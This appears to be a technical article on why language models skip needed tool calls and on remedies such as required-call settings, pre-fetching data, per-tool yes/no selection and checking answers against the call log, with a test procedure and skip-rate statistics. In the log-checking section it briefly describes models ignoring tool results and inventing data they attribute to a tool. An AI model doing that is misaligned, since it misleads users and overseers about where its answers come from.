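Rewarding correct final answers can increase or decrease tool use, depending on the problems. It increased the number of calls in most of the training runs by Zeng and colleagues. Qwen2.5-32B's rounds of tool calls per problem rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and 4.1 on two sets of difficult competition problems. On the easier GSM8K problems, they fell from 1.0 to 0.5, although the reward didn't penalize calls. A model can therefore learn to skip a tool on problems that resemble ones it usually solves without it.

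Penalties on calls can cause underuse more directly. In the scheme that Zeng and colleagues used, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and each call takes 0.05 off the reward for a correct answer. Let *m* be the chance of being right from memory and *t* the chance with one call. The expected rewards are then:

from memory: 2m − 1

with one call: 2t − 1 − 0.05t

Calling the tool gives a higher expected reward when *m* is less than 0.975 × t. If the tool brings accuracy to 95%, the model learns to call it when its memory is less than about 93% reliable, which is close to what most users would want. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 71%, and the model would learn to answer from memory even when it is wrong one time in four. Users for whom errors are serious would see this as underuse, though the model would be doing what its training rewarded.

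Zeng and colleagues measured a small loss of accuracy under the mild penalty, but it may be due to chance. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8% on a single competition set of 30 problems, a difference of about one problem. A penalty on reply length could also discourage calls, because each call adds text, but the researchers didn't test one.

Training on examples has had mixed effects. Sun and colleagues trained three models on 900 examples that showed a direct answer where the model being trained had succeeded alone and a tool call where it had failed. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only Qwen3-1.7B made clearly fewer calls. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before. Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier method that halved the calls on arithmetic and factual questions by training models to call tools only when their confidence was low. Training on examples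 can also overcorrect, as the *When2Call* experiments showed.

These experiments show that training can move the threshold for calling a tool, but they don't isolate the effect of one-sided examples. The direct test would be to train copies of one model on sets of examples in which a tool is needed always, never, or half of the time, and then give all the copies the same new tasks.

### Instructions that compete with the call

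A prompt often asks for things besides tool use, such as a short answer, and a tool call can conflict with them. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-72B, which almost stopped calling its tools when one version of the prompt asked for only the option letter. Low effort settings have a similar effect, according to Anthropic. Models learn how to respond to these settings in training, so this cause overlaps with the previous one.

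The evidence that long prompts make models skip tools is weaker. Anthropic's warning about Haiku 5.5 doesn't separate the effect of long prompts from that of low effort, and OpenAI's results for leaner prompts don't include how often the models called tools.

Thinking could also weaken an instruction to use a tool, by giving the model room to talk itself out of it. Ke and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with three system prompts, with thinking off and on:

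| System prompt | Missed calls, thinking off → on | Needless calls, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded (short) | 2.8% → 15.7% | 34.4% → 1.9% |
| Neutral | 17.3% → 19.1% | 29.7% → 0.7% |
| Directive (emphatic) | 13.8% → 20.2% | 26.0% → 0.4% |

Thinking made the model less likely to call the tool, whether or not the tool was needed. It increased missed calls under every prompt and nearly eliminated needless ones. If thinking had just made the model worse at following instructions, the model should also have broken the directive prompt's rule against needless calls more often.

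The emphatic prompt shows how an instruction can affect cases it wasn't meant for. It included a "MUST NOT call" clause for requests that no tool fits. Ke and colleagues think this clause also discouraged calls where a tool did fit, which would explain why the short prompt led to fewer missed calls than the emphatic one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral prompt led to even more missed calls than the emphatic one with thinking off.

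Most of the missed calls were also predictable before the model began thinking. With thinking on, a detector that read the end of the prompt predicted Qwen3-4B's missed calls with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.61 for needless calls. So when this model skips a tool, the cause often seems to be present before it writes any reasoning.

### Why emphasis could work

Each of the four causes could explain why "you MUST use this tool" sometimes helps, but they predict different patterns:

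| Cause | What emphasis would change | A result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The model calls despite its high estimate of its own accuracy, and the estimate stays wrong | Telling the model how often it errs on such questions works as well as emphasis |
| Need registered but not acted on | The registered need has more influence on the action | Calls increase mainly where a probe detects a need |
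| Training | Emphasis offsets a learned reluctance | Models trained with larger call penalties need stronger wording |
| Competing instructions | The tool instruction outweighs the others | Deleting the request for brevity works as well as emphasis |

Existing prompt experiments best fit a general shift in the model's threshold for calling tools. Instructions about tools mostly raise or lower needed and needless calls together, and offsetting a learned reluctance or a competing instruction would have the same effect. If emphasis mainly helped the model act on a need it had already recognized, the extra calls should fall mostly on tasks that need the tool. Overconfidence is also compatible with a general shift, because a lower threshold makes even an overconfident model call tools more often.

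Researchers could test this directly by using probes to record the necessity and action scores for the same questions with plain and emphatic wording. If emphasis raised the action score equally on easy and hard questions, it would be making the model more likely to call the tool whether or not it needed to.

Outside researchers can probe activations only in open models, because they need access to the weights. They can't check whether the activations of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra indicate that a tool is needed when the model doesn't call it. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same probes on their own models.

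## What makes tool use reliable without relying on emphasis?

Developers can't correct what happens inside a commercial model, but they can change the software around it so that less depends on the model's own choice. This matters most for agents, because small skip rates compound over a long task. If a task needs *n* tool calls and the model skips each one with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that it makes all of them is:

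(1 − s)ⁿ

If a task needs 20 tool calls and the model independently skips each one 2% of the time, it makes all 20 in about 67% of runs. In the other third, at least one step relies on the model's memory, but the answer reads just as fluently and no error message appears. To make all 20 calls in 95% of runs, the model would have to skip each call no more than about 0.26% of the time.

Real skips may not be independent. At the same 2% rate, the share of complete runs could be as low as 60%, if no run contains more than one skip, or as high as 98%, if the model skips either all 20 calls in a run or none.

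Emphatic wording can reduce skipped tool calls, but it also tends to add unnecessary ones, and a prompt tuned for one model can fail on its successor. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually keeps Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. That line is about thinking, but an instruction to search could also stop working without warning.

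### Requiring a call

Developers can require a tool call through a setting in the API, the interface their software uses to send requests to a model. The model then can't skip the call on any request that includes the setting. The setting can't stay on for a whole conversation, because a model that has to call a tool in every reply can never write its final answer. *Use tool choice*, Moonshot AI's guide for its Kimi models, describes requiring a call on the first turn and switching back to automatic mode after the search.

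Requiring a tool call doesn't ensure that the model will use the tool well. The model may write a poor query or ignore the result, and if the developer requires a call without naming the tool, the model may pick the wrong one.

Several current models don't accept the setting at all:

| Model | Thinking | Required calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Always on | Accepted |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Always on | Rejected |
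| Claude Opus 5 | On by default | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Always on | Rejected |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The model decides when to think | Rejected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On by default | Accepted |
| Kimi K3 | Always on | Accepted, unless the request names a particular tool |

A model that always thinks can still accept required tool calls, as Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 do. Sonnet 5.5 rejects them, even though *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's comparison of the current models, doesn't list Sonnet 5.5's thinking as always on.

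Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains the change. A required call would skip the model's thinking, and the model would then work out the problem inside the tool's arguments, making them worse. For models that still accept required calls, Anthropic says that starting the reply inside a tool call shouldn't reduce performance. It gives no figures for either claim.

In *The model that wouldn't be forced*, the programmer Cockayne (2026) describes running into the restriction on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Requests to both models returned an error before the model processed them. Cockayne had been requiring calls to a made-up tool only to get answers in a fixed format, and could switch to a setting that enforces the format directly. That setting doesn't help a developer who needs the model to run a search.

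For real tools, Anthropic recommends automatic mode and a prompt that names the tool. If a particular turn must include a call, the developer can add a system message after the user's latest message. That message should identify the tool, make clear that this turn can't go without a call, and ask Claude to open its reply with it. The model can still skip the call, because the message is an instruction and doesn't force one. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions "reliably" but doesn't publish a rate.

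### Fetching the information before the model answers

A harness can also run the tool itself before the model writes anything, so the model can't skip the call. For the library question, the harness could look up the maintainers' list of releases and add "version 5.0, September 2026" to the context along with the user's message.

The best evidence for putting a tool's result directly in the prompt comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's molecule questions, where doing so made comparisons between models depend much less on the wording. But they already knew which result each question needed. A real harness has to work that out, which is easy when a request contains an order number and hard when a user asks an open question.

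Fetching on every request also adds delay and expense, and the extra text can make answers worse. In the study by Wu, Lee and colleagues, searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on about a third of the entities it already described well.

Code can take over other steps too. OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that the model always calls in sequence. For example, if `mark_location` always follows `query_location`, the query function can also do the marking. Code should also fill in arguments that the application already has, such as an order number that the user selected from a menu. The model can't skip a step that code handles. If code handles 15 of the 20 calls and the model still has a 2% chance of skipping each of the other five, the share of complete runs rises from 67% to 90%.

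### Making the model decide on every tool

In ordinary tool use, a model can skip a tool without ever mentioning it. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, describe a design that requires an explicit decision on each one. It has three stages:

1. A selector model reads the user's message and a list of tools in ordinary language. It writes a short passage of reasoning, then the name of every tool followed by YES or NO.
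2. A simple program reads this list and runs each tool marked YES.
3. Another model receives the results and writes the reply.

The researchers compared this with the models' built-in tool calls, using the same tool descriptions. They wrote 32 messages to two fictional assistants, one for a music venue's customers and one for mental health support. Six messages needed no tool, 12 needed one and 14 needed several. The models received each message five times under each of two versions of the prompts, making 6,400 trials in total. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

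| Model | Built-in tool calls | Natural Language Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |

Average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%, and every model improved. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout account for nearly half of the total gain, and the other eight models gained about 12 points on average. Kimi K2's score of 40% is low enough to suggest a problem with how it formatted its calls or how the hosting service handled them, as well as poor choices.

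The design changes several things at once, including the output format, the separate step for choosing tools and the need to name every tool, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The scoring also treats a missing tool and an extra one as the same failure. But the built-in calls failed more often on messages that needed several tools, as they would if models were overlooking some of the tools.

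The plain format of Natural Language Tools may help models that plan a call and then fail to make it, because writing YES is enough to run the tool. Sun and colleagues saw this failure when they asked two Llama models to reason about tools first, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. No one has tested that model with the plain format, though.

Wording still matters. When GPT-5 nano rewrote the prompts and tool descriptions, accuracy with Natural Language Tools fell from 89.6% to 85.3%, while accuracy with built-in tool calls stayed at about 69%.

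The design's selection step used 905 tokens per trial, 31% fewer than the 1,319 used by built-in calls. But the design always needs a second model call to write the reply, so it is slower on messages that need no tool. Johnson and colleagues tested only single messages and tools without arguments, which excludes search queries. They also didn't compare the design with required calls.

Their tools included transferring a customer to a human and looking up past purchases. The user's message determines whether such a tool applies, so the selector doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. That judgement may be much harder to get from a yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered "no" to all of Cheng and colleagues' factual questions.

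### Training the choice

Training can improve a model's choice of whether to use a tool. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) first trained a model on examples of tool use and then applied reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the model's working tool calls from below one per attempt to about one. Its accuracy also rose on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

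More often, researchers have tried to reduce needless calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO, a method that adds a penalty for tool use to the reinforcement learning objective and reduces redundant calls without making answers less accurate. Too large a penalty, though, can cause underuse.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) tries to design a training reward that penalizes only the tool calls a model doesn't need. It adds training attempts without tools, which show whether the model can solve a question alone. A trainer could then penalize calls on a question that the model solves in seven of eight such attempts, but not on one that it solves only once. These extra attempts increase the computing time that training takes.

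The effect of a training method can depend on the model's size. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, tool calls increased more in smaller models, such as one with 3 billion parameters.

Training is the least practical remedy for most developers. They need access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, along with examples from their own application, and they have to train again when they change models. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning for applications with many functions or difficult tasks.

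### Checking the answer against the log

A harness keeps a log of every tool call, with its arguments and result. It can check the log before it shows an answer to the user.

The simplest check is whether the model made the necessary call. If a user asks for a library's current version, the log should contain a successful search that includes the library's name. If it doesn't, the harness can return the answer to the model and tell it that the search is missing, or run the search itself and give the model the result. OpenAI's sample code for one programming language uses the strictest version of this check, which stops the program with the error "the model did not call get_horoscope".

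Bronder's controller program, which led Qwen3-32B to correct all of its wrong answers, comes closest to testing this approach. The controller had exact information about which value each task needed, the main condition for such a check to work.

Suppose the check detects a share *d* of the skipped calls, and the model makes the call in a share *r* of the answers that come back to it. The remaining skip rate is then:

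s × (1 − d × r)

If *s* is 2% and both *d* and *r* are 95%, the remaining rate is 0.2%, and the share of 20-call runs that are complete rises from 67% to 96%. The harness should limit retries so that a model that keeps skipping the call doesn't run forever.

Another check uses software to extract the numbers, dates and names from the answer and look for each one in the tool results in the log. If a search returned 5.0 and the answer gives 4.2, the software flags the 4.2. This catches ignored results, which a check for missing calls can't. It also catches invented data that a model attributes to a tool.

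Comparing claims with the log is less exact than checking it for a call. Totals, rounded figures and converted units don't appear in the log, so the software has to recalculate them or have another model judge whether they follow from the results. If 20 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and the check finds 19 of them but also flags 3% of the good answers, about 60% of its flags are false alarms. That is acceptable if a flag only makes the model take another turn, but not if it blocks the answer. Neither check can detect a wrong tool result that the model has copied correctly.

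Checking the final answer is too late to prevent an irreversible action. If an agent must read the refund policy before it pays a refund, developers can build the refund tool so that it won't run until the log shows that the agent has opened the policy. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also advises developers to check with the user before executing calls with significant consequences, such as placing an order.

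### A test procedure

A developer needs to know how often a model skips calls in a particular application, and published rates vary too much to answer that. A test could follow these steps:

1. Write tasks whose answers the model can't guess. A mock tool can return an invented value that differs from the real one, as in Soni's benchmark. Some tasks should lack words such as "current" or "latest", which make the need for a search obvious.
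2. Add control tasks that need no tool but are close to its subject. For a currency converter, one could ask for the euro's currency code.
3. Word the tasks and prompts in several ways. Having another model rewrite them, as Johnson and colleagues did, avoids favouring the developer's own style. At least one version should ask for a very short answer, since this nearly stopped Qwen2.5-72B from calling tools.
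4. Run the tasks in the real harness, and include some long conversations. Ronacher could reproduce the made-up fields in Opus 4.8's calls only with another user's session records, and removing earlier thinking from the history halved the error rate.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the effort level, the system prompt or the set of tools.

The results need separate counts, because each fault has a different remedy:

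| Task | Tool call | Answer | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the tool | None | Any | Skipped call |
| Needs the tool | Valid | Doesn't use the returned value | Ignored result |
| Needs the tool | Valid | Uses the returned value | Correct use |
| Control | Any | Any | Needless call |
| Control | None | Wrong, or a refusal to answer | Lost answer |
| Control | None | Right | Correct restraint |

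On tasks that need the tool, evaluators should separately count calls that the harness can't run. In the final answer, these look the same as cases where the model never called the tool, but a strict format setting may fix them.

A clean result means little if the test is small. If the true skip rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no skips in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest skip rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

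p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

If a model skips no tool calls in 300 trials, its skip rate is probably no higher than about 1%. A single skip in 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Cockayne tried automatic mode twice, and the model called the tool both times, which is compatible with a skip rate of up to 78%. For 95% of 20-call runs to have no skips, the rate must be below 0.26%, and showing that takes about 1,170 trials without a skip.

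Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, because a model may skip the tool on one kind of question nearly every time. If each task runs *m* times and the correlation between its runs is ρ, the trials are worth only about:

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 30 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.8%. Writing more tasks is therefore better than running the same ones more often.

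Comparing two models takes larger samples. A developer needs about 770 independent trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the skip rate from 1% to 3% after a model change, at the usual 5% significance level.

### Which method suits which case

The right method depends mostly on whether the developer can tell in advance which requests need a tool:

| Situation | Suitable method | What can still go wrong |
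|---|---|---|
| Every request needs the same kind of data | The harness fetches it first | The model ignores the data |
| The harness can recognise the requests that need a tool, but the model must write the query | A required call on the first turn or, if the model rejects this, a plain instruction and a log check | The query is poor |
| There are several tools, and the user's message determines which ones apply | A yes-or-no decision on each tool | Replies are slower, and the selector can still choose wrongly |
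| An action is safe only after a check | The harness blocks the action until the log shows the check | The check doesn't cover the actual problem |
| The need depends on what the model knows | The model decides, and the developer measures the skip rate | The model skips some needed calls |

Fetching every time pays off only if enough requests need the tool. Write *q* for the share that do, *G* for the average loss that the tool prevents on those requests, and *k* for the cost of a call. If the model would otherwise make no needless calls, always fetching is better when:

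q × s × (G − k) > (1 − q) × k

Suppose avoiding one error is worth 20 extra searches, the model skips 10% of the searches it needs, and a search raises accuracy by 70 percentage points on questions that need one. Searching on every request is then better than letting the model decide if more than about 43% of requests need a search. If avoiding one error is worth 200 extra searches, the threshold falls to about 7%.

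Extra instructions to use a tool are often better left out when a model already uses it at the right times. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's tests, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the general questions and at least 90% of the news questions. On an equal mix of the two kinds of question, searching every time would more than double the number of searches, and about nine in ten of the added searches would be for general questions.

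Developers can still influence these models by raising the effort setting or by stating plainly when the tool applies. With an open model, they can also add a gate that reads its activations.

Fixed rules are hardest to apply to long research tasks, because each search depends on what the previous one found. No one can list the necessary calls in advance, so the harness can't require them or fetch their results. It can still compare the claims in the final report with the pages the agent opened, and send back any claim that has no source among them.
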